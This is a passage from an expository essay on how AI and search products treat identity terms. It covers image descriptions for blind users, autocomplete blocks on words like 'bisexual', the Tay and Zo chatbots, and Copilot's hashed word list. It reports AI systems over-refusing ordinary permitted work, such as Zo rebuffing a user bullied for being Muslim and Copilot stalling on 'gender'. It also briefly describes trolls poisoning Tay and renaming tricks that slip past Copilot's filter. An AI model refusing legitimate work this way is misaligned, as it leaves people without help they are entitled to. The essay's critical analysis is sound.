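Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users, who rely on image descriptions and could also be harmed by bad ones, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, and 11 were transgender or otherwise not cisgender. Three people were in both groups.

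Nineteen participants knew that others had misdescribed them, usually by getting their race or gender wrong. Nine of the 11 transgender and non-binary participants said that being misdescribed had affected them badly, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. This gives some support to Facebook's decision to treat gender more strictly than race, although the numbers are small.

Participants nevertheless wanted to know more about other people's appearance than descriptions usually included. Nineteen said this mattered most when a conversation was about identity. One Black DeafBlind man argued online with an activist, who told him he was behaving like a typical man talking to a woman. He hadn't known she was a woman. An Indian participant didn't learn until late that a colleague complaining about unequal pay was Black, and thought they might have talked about such things earlier if she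 had known. A sighted person would probably have learned both facts from a profile picture.

They were less keen to have these details in every description. Only three regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities when posting pictures for people they knew. Some worried that constant labels would give identity more emphasis than a sighted person gives it at a glance, or would pressure members of minorities to disclose more than they wanted.

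The 25 participants nearly agreed on wording. They wanted describers to use the words that the person in the picture uses. When a describer doesn't know those words, 24 of the 25 preferred visible details, such as "a person with darker skin", to identity labels, such as "Black". Describers could also mention clothes and hairstyle instead of gender, or a white cane instead of "blind".

This compromise lets blind readers draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do, but it has weaknesses. One participant asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived colour. Some transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender, because a correct label affirms it. Two people thought that a sighted describer who has made an assumption about identity should share it. Hanley and colleagues add that a short description gives each detail too much weight. If a description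 mentions only a "person" and "red nail polish", most readers will take the polish as a statement about gender, and the company will have led them to that reading by choosing to mention it.

The interviewees disagreed about whether AI should describe race, gender and disability at all. Six wanted companies to release such features and improve them later. Nine wanted companies to deal with the risks first, and ten doubted that AI was suitable for the task. One of those in favour preferred "something rather than nothing", even if some identities were wrong. Another participant expected to have to correct a wrong gender every time they uploaded a photograph. Twenty-four said that people should control how software describes them and be able to opt out.

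Fifteen participants brought up AI bias themselves. The interviewers raised it with the rest, which may have made some answers more cautious. The first author recruited people through her contacts in the blind community, including activist leaders, so the group was probably more used to discussing identity than most screen reader users. The interviews also took place when automatic descriptions were little more than lists of objects, which are easier to turn down than a tool that can describe a whole scene and answer questions about it.

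### Assistants that answer questions about people

Some newer tools use the identity labels that Facebook avoided. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) examined how blind people use Be My AI, an assistant that describes photographs from a phone. It called people "woman" or "man", estimated their age and sometimes gave an ethnicity, such as "East Asian". Participants valued the detailed descriptions but noticed errors, and three said the assistant had got someone's gender wrong. In one case it mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair. Because the assistant also described hair and clothing, the participants' approval doesn't show that they would miss the identity labels.

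Other systems have been more reluctant to describe people. A blind man in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) had learned that an earlier question-answering tool would do so only if he said he was visually impaired. Otherwise, such models typically left people out for privacy reasons. Describing people on this condition gives blind users more information than a blanket rule does, but they have to disclose a disability to learn what a sighted person can see, and a sighted stranger could make the same claim. In a related fault, ChatGPT's live video mode repeatedly assumed that participants could see and asked them to check things by eye.

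More detailed descriptions also leave more room for invention. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a description of a woman that presents her upright posture and steady gaze as possible signs of a vision impairment. The accompanying assessment found no visual evidence for this. Facebook's software could not have produced such a sentence because it could only choose from a list of 97 concepts. An assistant that writes freely can imply a disability without using any word a blocklist would catch.

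Refusals can be just as clumsy. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) reproduces replies from models that declined to edit a photograph to suggest a different race or sexual orientation. One reply explained that such images "could reinforce stereotypes or be discriminatory". This is reasonable for sexual orientation, because a photograph doesn't show it and the model would have to rely on a stereotype. Race is different because it is partly a matter of visible features, yet the models treated the two alike in their replies. A model that refuses to make these edits may still describe the same person when asked.

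Several of these difficulties would ease if the label came from the person in the photograph. Some of Bennett and colleagues' participants suggested that a social network could, with a person's consent, add the pronouns from their profile to descriptions of their pictures. Hanley and colleagues consider a version that uses facial recognition to find the profile, but point out that people would then have to accept facial recognition to avoid a wrong description. Google Photos now has a similar feature on a smaller scale. According to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, users can save details about the people in their albums, including their gender, for the assistant to use. However, the album's owner enters the gender, and may not know the person well.

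## Search suggestions about groups of people

Search engines also put words beside the names of groups, but the words come from other users' searches rather than a model's analysis of a photograph. When someone types "best star trek", Google looks for common and trending searches that begin the same way and offers endings such as "series" or "episodes". Google said in 2020 that its suggestions also depend on the searcher's language and location. In 2018 it estimated that the feature reduced typing by about 25% and saved users more than 200 years of typing a day.

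Search suggestions work badly when the search begins with a group of people. In 2013 UN Women, the United Nations body for women's rights, built an advertising campaign on real suggestions, including "women shouldn't have rights" and "women should be slaves". The software bases its suggestions on what users type. Pornographic suggestions appear for "lesbian" in the same way, because many people who type the word want pornography and each of their searches counts as much as any other.

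Outsiders can also plant suggestions. In Search Engine Land's *How Google Instant’s Autocomplete Suggestions Work* (2011), the journalist Danny Sullivan describes a man who paid people on a site for small online jobs to run particular searches until Google began suggesting them. Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues note in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (2020) that rare searches are the most vulnerable because few genuine searches compete with the planted ones. Small groups are therefore probably more exposed than large ones.

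### From complaint to filter

Hazen and colleagues at Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing, describe how a company typically finds and removes bad suggestions. The process starts with complaints from users, who can report a suggestion on both Google and Bing. Moderators usually remove reported suggestions quickly. But users mostly report the obvious cases, and moderators may not recognise an insult from another culture. For example, "black and tan" is a beer cocktail in the United States, but in Ireland it recalls a brutal force sent to suppress the independence movement.

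Companies employ red teams, testers who try to provoke bad suggestions before the public sees them. Engineers can then search the logs for similar examples. They might collect every search of the form "[name] is ..." and ask people to label the most frequent endings, which turns up new insults quickly. Another method groups searches that lead users to click on similar results, so that a new wording of a known insult appears with the old one. A partly trained classifier can also pick out borderline searches for people to label.

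Another method ignores the wording of a search and checks which pages it would return. If those pages are pornographic, the company avoids suggesting the search. This check is the most dangerous one for identity terms, because an inoffensive word can fail it when pornographers use that word often.

The labelled examples then go into several kinds of filter. A blocklist of single words suits only terms that are offensive in every context. "Scum", for example, is an insult after someone's name but harmless in "what is pond scum". A list of complete searches lets a moderator remove a suggestion at once, but it misses misspelled versions. Engineers can also write rules that match any person's name combined with any word from a list of insults. These rules are accurate for short, common searches but miss longer ones.

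Trained classifiers catch more but also produce more false positives. "Stupid girl jennifer nettles" looks like abuse of a singer, but "Stupid Girl" is one of her songs. Hazen and colleagues suggest checking such searches against a database of song titles, books and businesses.

### One suggestion, a pattern or a whole word

After finding a bad suggestion, the team still has to decide how much to remove.

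| What the team blocks | Example | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | "are women evil" | A reworded insult takes its place |
| A pattern | Any group's name followed by "evil" or a similar word | Song titles, news and honest questions disappear too |
| Every suggestion for a word or phrase | Anything after "women are" | Harmless endings disappear along with the insults |

According to its current help page, Google removes the reported prediction and "closely-related variations", which falls between the first two rows. But patterns can go out of date. After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, Google offered no suggestions about the attempt. In a letter to a US senator, Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, blamed a rule against predictions of hypothetical violence toward current politicians. The rule had made sense before the attempt but was out of date afterward,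 because the violence was no longer hypothetical.

One reason to block all suggestions is that even an accurate filter can let offensive ones through. Suppose there are 40 offensive searches that could be suggested after "women are", and a filter catches 95% of them. On average two get through, and they move up the list because the filter has removed the other 38. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 87%. Hazen and colleagues describe a remedy called the N-strike rule. If the filter finds N or more problematic searches near the top of the original list, the user sees no suggestions.

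The rule is effective, but it is based only on the number of bad searches, not on how many useful ones it discards or who made them. If enough people search for pornography about lesbians, lesbians also lose the suggestions for films and legal advice.

A search engine may filter the suggestions for a vulgar word but offer none for an identity term. Slate's *Sex, Violence, and Autocomplete Algorithms* (2013) reports a test of 110 sex-related words on Google and Bing. Google offered no suggestions for "dick", while Bing removed the obscene ones and kept "dick's sporting goods". Bing offered none for "homosexual", although it evidently could have filtered those suggestions too. A Microsoft spokesperson explained that "seemingly benign queries can lead to adult content".

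### The blocks on "lesbian" and "bisexual"

Google's handling of identity terms became much more visible on September 8, 2010, when it launched Google Instant, which loaded search results as the user typed. If Google had blocked a word, the page stayed blank until the user pressed Enter. The hacker magazine *2600* invited readers to find blocked words. *Google Instant Blacklist Attributed to Imperfect Autocomplete* (Boulton, 2010) reported that the magazine's list included "lesbian" and "bisexual". Typing "Latina" also left the page blank.

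The pattern made little sense as a judgment about offensive language. According to *Tell Google*, a petition from the same month, "gay", "queer", "dyke" and "transgender" all brought up results as people typed. Queerty's *Why Does Google’s New ‘Instant’ Feature Exclude Lesbians and Bisexuals?* found that "ex-gay" did too. Google showed results for "lesbian rights" and "lesbian art", but only to people who kept typing after the results went blank.

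Google said that software, not editors, had chosen which words to block. In a forum post quoted by The Advocate (2010), an employee said Google might remove a search if its results seemed pornographic, even if the search broke no rule. Search Engine Land's *Good News, Lesbians* partly confirmed this. It found that three of the first five results for "lesbians" were pornographic. None of the top results for "lesbian" were, yet Google was blocking that word too. Google called the block on "lesbian" a bug and said it was trying to fix it.

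Google took much longer to unblock "bisexual". Faith Cheltenham, president of the advocacy group BiNet USA, told International Business Times' *Google Autocomplete Still Blocking 'Bisexual'* (2014) that she had first contacted Google's help desk in 2009. The company promised a fix then too. In September 2012 BiNet USA announced that Google had unblocked the word, and Techdirt's *Google Drops 'Bisexual' From Its Taboo Words List* (2012) listed new suggestions such as "bisexual rights" and "bisexual parenting".

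The reversal was only partial. A reader's comment on BiMedia's *Googling bisexuals* quoted Cheltenham, who is also a programmer, as expecting a delay of six months to a year while Google gathered enough data on what people typed after the word. A year later, BiMedia's *Google under fire for bi erasure* reported that Google was working "pretty much as it did a year ago".

Apple flagged "bisexual" as inappropriate in the description of Sarah Prager's app about LGBT history, but withdrew the objection within a day of her starting a petition. Her next petition, *Unblock the word "bisexual"* (2013), targeted Google. She reported that Google now suggested "bisexual community" if the user typed past the first word, but did not suggest "am i bisexual" or "bisexual help". In May 2014 International Business Times found that Google still showed mostly blanks for "bisexual", although "lesbian" and "transgender"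 worked normally by then. The petition's page now records a victory with 15,437 supporters, but doesn't date the victory.

Google defended its blocking of "bisexual" throughout by saying that the word often appeared with pornography. The Advocate's *To Google, 'Bisexual' Still Equals Porn* (2014) replied that "gay porn" returned 527 million results and "bisexual porn" only 40 million, yet "gay" had suggestions. These totals are weak evidence, partly because "gay" alone supposedly returned only 302 million results, fewer than the narrower search "gay porn". Such a filter would also depend more on the share of pornography among a word's results than on its total amount, and that share could well have been higher for "bisexual".

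Google could have offered suggestions for "bisexual" even if pornography used the word heavily. Prager asked the company to exempt the word from its filter so that bisexual resources could appear. A Google spokesperson told International Business Times that the fix was not a matter of unblocking a single term. That is plausible for a system that filtered billions of searches automatically, but it doesn't explain why suggestions had returned for "lesbian" but not for "bisexual".

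### "Are Jews evil"

Google moved much faster in December 2016, after the journalist Carole Cadwalladr wrote in The Observer about typing "are jews" into the search box. Google had suggested "are jews a race?", "are jews white?", "are jews christians?" and "are jews evil?" The company removed the last of these within hours of hearing about it, and also removed "are women evil". It left "are Muslims bad" in place without explaining the difference. CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016) confirmed with its own screenshots that this suggestion still appeared.

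Removing one search suggestion is much easier than restoring a blocked word. A moderator can add "are jews evil" to a blocklist in minutes, and nobody will miss it. To restore "bisexual", engineers had to loosen a filter and accept some risk of suggesting pornography. The antisemitic suggestion also drew more public pressure because a national newspaper had printed it, whereas bisexual campaigners had to draw attention to suggestions that were missing.

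Google's response in 2016 left other insults available, but the company later went further. Hazen and colleagues found that by 2020 neither Google nor Bing suggested any endings for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are". As with "bisexual", every suggestion was blocked, but these phrases invite generalisations about a whole religion, and blocking them need not affect someone looking for a Jewish museum. The block also treated the three groups alike.

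Google treated religions less evenly in early 2010, when it showed no suggestions for "islam is" but many for other religions, some of them insulting. Google told Sullivan that a human reviewer had blocked the phrase, mistakenly believing that the hate policy covered religions. The policy covered people, so Google might filter suggestions for "jews are" but not for "judaism is". Sullivan was unconvinced and proposed removing every negative suggestion about any person, company or group.

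Removing only the negative suggestions would be simpler, but it can make the list look like an endorsement. For a divisive public figure, a filter that removes "is a liar" and "is evil" may leave only "is awesome" and "is great". Hazen and colleagues, who give this example, suggest keeping only neutral endings in such cases.

Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, compared Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo and found that moderation was still uneven. Overall, the engines moderated suggestions heavily for sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples, and more lightly for age and gender. One engine offered no suggestions for many searches in the heavily moderated categories. Another allowed stereotypes in most categories and completed "Why are Jews so" with "cheap" and "rich".

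### What people want removed

These differences would matter less if people agreed on which suggestions are bad. In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) investigated this in a series of experiments with crowdworkers. Starting from real search logs, they varied the words the user had typed, what the user might have been looking for, and the list of suggestions. They then compared the crowdworkers' reasons for objecting with a list of known problems.

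Some suggestions were objectionable on their own, and others only because of what the user had typed. Hazen and colleagues give the example of someone who types "why do teens" and gets the suggestion "commit suicide". A worried parent might reasonably search for the whole phrase, but the first three words don't indicate that the user is asking about suicide. Olteanu and colleagues warn that companies can overlook such cases if the people who label their data see only the complete suggestion.

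The same suggestion can also offend one person and not another. Hazen and colleagues give the example of "[name] is gay", which may not trouble someone who is openly gay but may offend someone who regards being gay as shameful. Such disagreements are usually settled by a majority vote among labellers, but Hazen and colleagues question whether that is appropriate. A majority might see nothing wrong with a suggestion that a small group has good reason to find hurtful, or it might find the word "gay" suspect wherever it appears. A blocklist that treated the word as suspect would remove gay people from the suggestions to avoid upsetting people who dislike them.

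Jhaver (2026) interviewed 20 regular search engine users for *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*. They broadly agreed that companies should remove clearly inappropriate suggestions, such as those leading to illegal content, and some also named stereotypes about identity. They expected more moderation from search engines than from social media. But they struggled to say where to draw the line in less obvious cases, because they wanted both reliable information and a range of viewpoints.

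Jhaver's participants also wanted more say in the decisions. They valued being able to report suggestions, but all of them said search engines made the reporting tools hard to find. They wanted to know what happened to a report and why, and many asked for personal controls such as word filters. Such controls would help someone who never wants to see a particular slur, but not the campaigners of 2012, who needed a way to restore suggestions. Most reporting tools would not have helped them either, because users have to select a bad suggestion to report, which they can't do when the list is empty.

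### Does a blank matter if anyone can keep typing?

For years, Google has answered complaints about missing suggestions by saying that predictions "don't limit what you can search for" (Google, 2016). Isakowitz made the same point in 2024. Google calls them predictions because they are meant to complete a search the user already had in mind. On this view, someone who gets no suggestion for "bisexual support groups" loses a second or two, just as Gmail users lose little by typing "her" themselves.

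A small laboratory study gives this some support. In *How users interact with query suggestions*, 18 people each completed 21 search tasks and accepted a suggestion in 54% of their searches. When they didn't accept one, what they typed still matched a suggestion almost 80% of the time, so many of them would apparently have run the same search without help. But participants also used suggestions for inspiration, and someone looking for inspiration doesn't yet have a search in mind. Queerty made this point about young lesbians, who might benefit from reading about lesbian art or rights "if they only knew to keep typing".

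Cheltenham made the stronger claim that the block also pushed bisexual organisations down the search results. If so, the defence would fail, because typing the whole word would not restore their ranking. Google says that its rules for suggestions do not apply to results, and the campaigners published no measurements that would show whether the rankings fell. Cheltenham also said that people had written about finding nothing on Google and considering suicide. These accounts are a reason to take the complaint seriously, but they can't establish whether the missing suggestions were the cause, since the full search returned millions of pages.

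The objection to the blank itself applies even if users lost no information. People who typed "bisexual" in 2014 got the same empty space as people who typed an obscenity, while "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" brought up ordinary suggestions. Anyone who noticed could reasonably conclude that Google considered the word improper. Cheltenham said the block served to "invisibilize our community", which already had trouble gaining acceptance from gay and lesbian people.

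Google removes insults about named people from its search suggestions so that nobody forms an impression of them "solely off predictions", as it wrote in 2020. If suggestions can affect how users see a person, showing none for one group's name might affect how they see that group. The effect is probably weaker, because many users won't notice that suggestions are missing or will blame a slow connection. None of these studies measured what people infer from missing suggestions.

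The defence is therefore convincing for "jews are", where showing no suggestions barely inconveniences users and treats similar groups alike. It is much weaker for "bisexual", because the company blocked suggestions for that group's name but not for the names of the most similar groups. Jeff Hermes, who directed a digital media law project at Harvard, thought a lawsuit over such a block would fail in the United States, where Google can filter its suggestions as it likes, but he called BiNet USA's complaint "a totally valid point".

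## Word lists in a chatbot and a coding assistant

Someone who gets no search suggestions can finish typing and still reach the results, but a chatbot user whose message is blocked because of one word gets only a refusal. This happened to people who mentioned Islam or a bar mitzvah to Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016. The effect of a block in Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, falls between these two, because a developer can type the missing line by hand.

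### How the matching works

A blocklist needs very little code. The software converts a text to lower case, splits it into words and looks up each word in the list. This method, called exact matching, misses any word spelled differently from the entries, including plurals missing from the list.

Partial matching also looks for the entry inside longer words. In *Let's Talk About Race*, Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) describe wordfilter, a public blocklist for Twitter bots that discards a post if any part of it matches an entry. The first four letters of "Pakistan" are a common slur for people of Pakistani origin, so an entry for the slur also blocks the country's name. The list's creator, Kazemi, said he was "willing to lose a few words like 'homogenous' and 'Pakistan'" rather than miss an insult. Schlesinger and colleagues reply that Pakistan is a whole country, and that blocking its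 name makes its people and diaspora invisible.

Users also disguise words by replacing letters with numbers or symbols. A programmer can respond with a regular expression, a pattern that matches several spellings of a word, such as those with "a", "4" or "@" in the same position. Each new pattern catches more disguised insults but may also catch more harmless words.

None of these methods accounts for what the writer means. Suppose a list contains the entry "trans" and the software treats an underscore as a space.

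| Text | What the writer is doing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody wants trans people here." | Insulting a group | Blocked |
| "I'm trans and I start a new job on Monday." | Describing themselves | Blocked |
| "The court ruled in favour of the trans student." | Reporting news | Blocked |
| trans_total = 0 | Naming a variable that adds up transactions | Blocked |

The check returns 1 if the text contains the entry and 0 if it doesn't, so it returns 1 for all four texts. Deleting the entry would let all four through, while matching parts of words would still block all four, along with "transport" and "translate". The programmer could require a second word from a list of insults, but that would still block a teenager who writes "they call me disgusting because I'm trans". Telling these texts apart requires software that takes the rest of the sentence into account, as moderation classifiers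 are meant to do.

The company must also choose which text to check. A filter on the user's message makes it harder to elicit offensive replies, but it also applies to whatever users write about themselves. A filter on the model's reply catches insults the user didn't ask for, but it would also block a kind answer such as "Nobody should bully you for being trans."

After a match, the product may delete the text, show nothing, display an error or send a prewritten reply. Users seldom learn which word caused the match. In December 2024, the most-voted open issue on the feedback site for Microsoft's programming software was a complaint about responses blocked on "Responsible AI" grounds, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilot's Obtuse 'Responsible AI' Refusal* (2024).

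### Tay and Zo

Microsoft had good reason to be nervous about Zo after its experience with Tay, a chatbot it released in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter and would also repeat phrases on command. Trolls flooded it with racist slogans. Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune that Tay had denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

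Schlesinger and colleagues recall that people who built Twitter bots could hardly believe Microsoft had apparently released Tay without a blocklist. A list would have stopped the racial slurs, but it could have stopped Holocaust denial only by blocking the word "Holocaust", which would also have kept Tay from discussing a memorial or a history lesson.

Zo appeared that December on a single messaging app (Fortune, 2016). Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* found that it refused to discuss politics, including Brexit and Black Lives Matter. Zo played games and sent jokes, so few users would have missed those subjects.

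But the refusals went well beyond politics. A journalist tested Zo for over a year and described the results in *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, an opinionated Quartz article with screenshots from 2017 and 2018. Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened when she wrote that she sometimes got bullied, but when she wrote that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had "no interest in chatting about religion" or told her to stop talking about politics. If a user kept returning to a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation.

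Zo treated some religions differently from others. It accepted a remark about going to church on Sunday, replying that it had to work afterwards, but dismissed a remark that a song had "played at my bar mitzvah." For a time, it responded with hostility even to greetings that contained the words "Iraq" or "Iran."

The journalist concluded that Microsoft had blocked Jewish concepts as well as the word "Jew". That is the simplest explanation, but Microsoft told her that it used machine learning and "semantic models" alongside rules. A trained model might have linked "bar mitzvah" to the antisemitic messages that Tay received, even if nobody had put the phrase on a list. Microsoft declined to explain the association. The user gets the same deflection either way, but an engineer can delete a list entry in a minute and may need much longer to find a learned association.

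A spokesperson defended the restrictions as "checks and balances to protect [Zo] from exploitation". The restrictions did give the product some protection from trolls. But a girl who told Zo she was being bullied over her hijab needed protection more than the software did, and Zo would have rebuked her.

The restrictions also failed at their main purpose at least once. In 2017 Zo called the Quran "very violent", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*, and Microsoft said it had corrected the fault. A filter that checks only the user's messages can't stop a model from raising a forbidden subject itself.

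Tay's weakness was that strangers could change what it said to everyone. Lauren Kunze, the chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, told Quartz that its bots stored details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything they kept for use with other people. She said organised trolls had tried several times to corrupt one of its bots and failed. This is the company's own account, but the method addresses the cause of Tay's failure without banning the word "Muslim".

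### Is avoiding race neutral?

Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, argue that a chatbot cannot avoid the subject of race and that ignoring the problem won't solve it. "There is no outside of race", they write. Race comes up in conversations about music, family history, dialect and advice to children as well as in racist abuse, so a chatbot built for general conversation will keep encountering it. If the designers remove words related to race, only some users will be able to talk about their ordinary lives.

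Their own conversation with Zo shows a related problem. Zo could identify many white, male electronic acts but had trouble identifying Black hip-hop artists. In September 2017 they told it about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the group up. They then asked what it thought, in a question containing a typo, and Zo answered only "Choctaw". The group's members descend from the Cayuga and Ojibway peoples, while the Choctaw come from the southeast of North America.

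The researchers suspect that the software associated the conversation with Indigenous nations and returned the name of one at random. They consider the reply racist because it treats thousands of nations as interchangeable. Some readers may see only a clumsy answer to a garbled question. In either case, a blocklist could have prevented the reply only by banning "Choctaw", which would leave Choctaw users worse off.

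The argument against blocking mentions of identity groups is weak for a product with a narrow purpose. A bank's chatbot that answers only questions about accounts insults nobody, and people often decline to discuss race and religion with strangers. But Microsoft presented Zo as a teenage friend, and a friend who will talk about church but not a bar mitzvah is treating Judaism as a less acceptable topic than Christianity.

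Refusing to discuss any religion would have been fairer, but it would still have harmed some users more than others. Google later did something similar when it offered no suggestions for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are". Under such a rule, a Muslim who is being bullied for their religion can't say why, which is a greater loss than a Christian being unable to make small talk about church.

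Schlesinger and colleagues propose training chatbots on many kinds of respectful conversation about race, and building groups of specialised bots that hand a subject over when one reaches its limits. A bot could then explain that it had not understood a reference, which would have been a better reply than an indifferent one, even with the technology of 2018. Current language models have learned from far more text and can usually respond sensibly to someone who reports bullying, so companies have less excuse for banning the topic.

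### Copilot's 1,170 words

Copilot suggests code while a developer types, much as Smart Compose suggests the rest of a sentence. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that Copilot came with a list of 1,170 blocked words. According to *Banned*, a news item from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, the list applied both to what developers wrote and to what Copilot generated. Besides offensive terms, it included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

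Some of those words are hard to avoid. A developer building an address form needs country names, and one working on election data needs the names of political movements. Dolan-Gavitt thought some words were on the list to avoid embarrassment, since no company wants to be the subject of "the next viral thread about AI gone awry".

GitHub stored the entries as hashes, scrambled codes that software can compare but people can't read, so developers couldn't check the list for a word they needed. Hashes also suit exact matching, because the hash of "transaction" is unrelated to the hash of "trans".

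Later complaints are consistent with exact matching. In early 2025, users of the discussion site Lemmy compared experiences in a thread titled *Copilot purposely stops working on code that contains hardcoded banned words*. One user reported that while typing "assert", a common programming command, they got no suggestions at "ass" until they typed the next letter. The opening post reported that Copilot stopped helping with transaction data if the names began with "trans_". However, NYU Tandon's item mentions no entries about gender or sexuality, so linking these faults to the 2021 list is only a plausible guess.

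Most of the complaints concerned gender. A person who worked in school technology wrote that Copilot would fill in "HomePhone" but not "Gender". Another participant had analysed census data about gender and sexual orientation without trouble, and a third got an answer when asking for a script that sorted contacts by gender. Much of the confusion probably came from mixing up Copilot's chat window, which answered such requests, with its automatic suggestions, which stalled.

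The same fault came up on GitHub's forum, in *Copilot stops working on gender*. One developer reported it as a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". Another worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are basic categories in the data.

The most careful test is in *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant*. A developer who uses R, a programming language for statistics, made a small table about five Canadian cities and asked Copilot to help write a function for each column.

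| Column | Copilot's suggestions |
|---|---|
| Population, median age, median income | Worked |
| Share of immigrants | Stalled at three points |
| Share with a university education | Worked |
| Share of transgender people | Stalled at three points |
| Share of data scientists | Worked |

The developer included the last row to rule out the possibility that Copilot stalled because programmers seldom write functions about immigrants or transgender people. Programmers presumably write even fewer functions about the share of data scientists in a city. The developer didn't repeat the test, and Copilot's suggestions can vary between attempts, but six stalls at the expected places are unlikely to be chance.

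The places where Copilot stopped also suggest that the filter was checking Copilot's suggestions rather than the text already in the file. The words "immigrant" and "transgender" were in the table at the top of the file, yet Copilot still suggested the functions for population and income. It stopped just before it would have had to write one of those words. This fits GitHub's description of a toxic-language filter that cuts a suggestion short or discards it. But the forum complaint described Copilot shutting down on most of the files in projects where gender was a common term, so the filter may have worked differently at different times.

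GitHub does not appear to have explained these stalls publicly. The closest thing to an explanation is an FAQ entry from January 2024, where GitHub wrote that Copilot had filters to block offensive language in prompts and to avoid suggestions "in sensitive contexts". The entry doesn't define that phrase, but a school's gender field could count as a sensitive context.

The current documentation is no more specific. As of 2026, GitHub's *Application card* for automatic suggestions describes filters for "harmful or offensive content" and tests for hate and unfairness. It doesn't mention a word list or rule one out. Copilot has changed a great deal since 2021 and may well have dropped the old list, but a developer whose suggestions stop at "gender" today has no official way to find out why.

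### What the two blocks cost

Zo's refusals hurt the person whose identity the blocked word named. The user mentioned her religion, asked for sympathy and got a contemptuous reply. She could also see why, because Zo said it didn't want to talk about religion.

When Copilot stops making suggestions, the effect is less insulting but harder to diagnose. A developer who types "gender" by hand loses a few seconds each time, perhaps some minutes over a long file, and may blame the internet connection first. Some people suggested adding "x_" to the start of a name, or writing "jander" and replacing it later. These workarounds make code harder to read, and a forgotten "jander" in a hospital database could cause errors.

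The people in the data may lose out even if the developer belongs to none of the groups concerned. One hospital employee was trying to reconcile how old and new systems recorded sex and gender identity, so that doctors would use patients' preferred names. The R developer worried that projects for immigrants or transgender people would get less help from AI than other projects. A few extra keystrokes are unlikely to stop such a project, but they make it slightly more work than one about university graduates.

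Word lists can also get in the way of moderation. One participant in the Lemmy thread was writing a script to detect slurs, and Copilot would not run until the slurs were gone from the file.

Another participant almost preferred that GitHub not fix the fault, because software that can tell transgender people from others could do serious harm. The worry is reasonable, but Copilot's filter was a poor safeguard, because a government that wanted a register of transgender people could pay someone to type the word by hand.

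GitHub had a better reason for caution, because code can apply a stereotype automatically. If Copilot completed a salary function with a lower figure for women and a hurried developer accepted it, the program would use that figure for every woman in the company. Blocking the word "gender" prevents that suggestion, but it also blocks thousands of harmless ones and doesn't prevent a function that uses first names instead.

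### When a list should expire

Word lists remain useful because they are quick to change and certain to block the words on them, as with Gmail's ban on pronouns. Retraining a model takes time and may not work. For a company in Microsoft's position on Tay's first day, a crude list would have been much better than nothing.

A word-list entry can become indefensible as circumstances change. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot blocks every message that contains "Muslim" during an organised attack and keeps the block after the attack ends.

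| | During the attack | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Messages blocked | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Abusive messages | 7,000 | 40 |
| Acceptable messages | 3,000 | 1,960 |
| Acceptable share of blocked messages | 30% | 98% |

During the attack, the block stops more than two abusive messages for every acceptable one, but three months later it stops 49 acceptable messages for every abusive one. The company won't notice unless someone reads a sample of the blocked messages, because a blocked conversation produces no offensive screenshots.

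Zo's restrictions still covered Islam and bar mitzvahs more than two years after Tay, long after any emergency had passed. Shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft about them, Zo began to react a little more mildly to "Jews" and "Arabs", changing the subject at first and leaving the conversation only later. A scheduled review should have prompted this change, rather than a journalist's email.

A sensible rule would require each entry to have a reason, a person responsible for it and an end date. The entry would lapse on that date unless someone could show that it still stops more harm than it causes. A slur with no common innocent use could stay on the list for years, with exceptions for people who have reclaimed it. The name of a religion, a country or a gender should probably stay for only days, since so many people need it for ordinary purposes.

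Microsoft says that some users of a different product, the general-purpose Copilot Chat, can now turn off its protection against harmful content for one conversation, so that the assistant can analyse or summarise material it would otherwise block. This would have suited the developer with the slur detector, but the block remains the permanent default. Someone who works with a gender field every day would have to turn it off again in each new conversation.

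## Filters on the text that models learn from

Developers filter pretraining text mainly so that the model won't learn to write pornography or abuse. They remove this text before training the model, so nobody can turn the filter off later, unlike the filter that a Copilot Chat user can turn off for one conversation. The trained model can still produce any word, but if many of the removed pages were about one group, it will probably write about that group less often and less well.

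### How missing pages change a model's answers

Language models such as Smart Compose learn which word is likely to come next. Suppose that 1,000 sentences in the raw data begin "She introduced her". The next word is "husband" in 600 of them, "wife" in 40 and something else in the other 360. "Wife" is not on the filter's list of forbidden words, but the filter removes half of the sentences with "wife" because they come from pages that contain a word on the list. It also removes 5% of the other 960 sentences. This leaves 932 sentences, 20 of which continue with "wife". A model that learns these proportions exactly will write "wife" 2.1% of the time instead of 4%.

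Researchers measure such damage with the model's loss on a text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. For a text of *n* words, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × [ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

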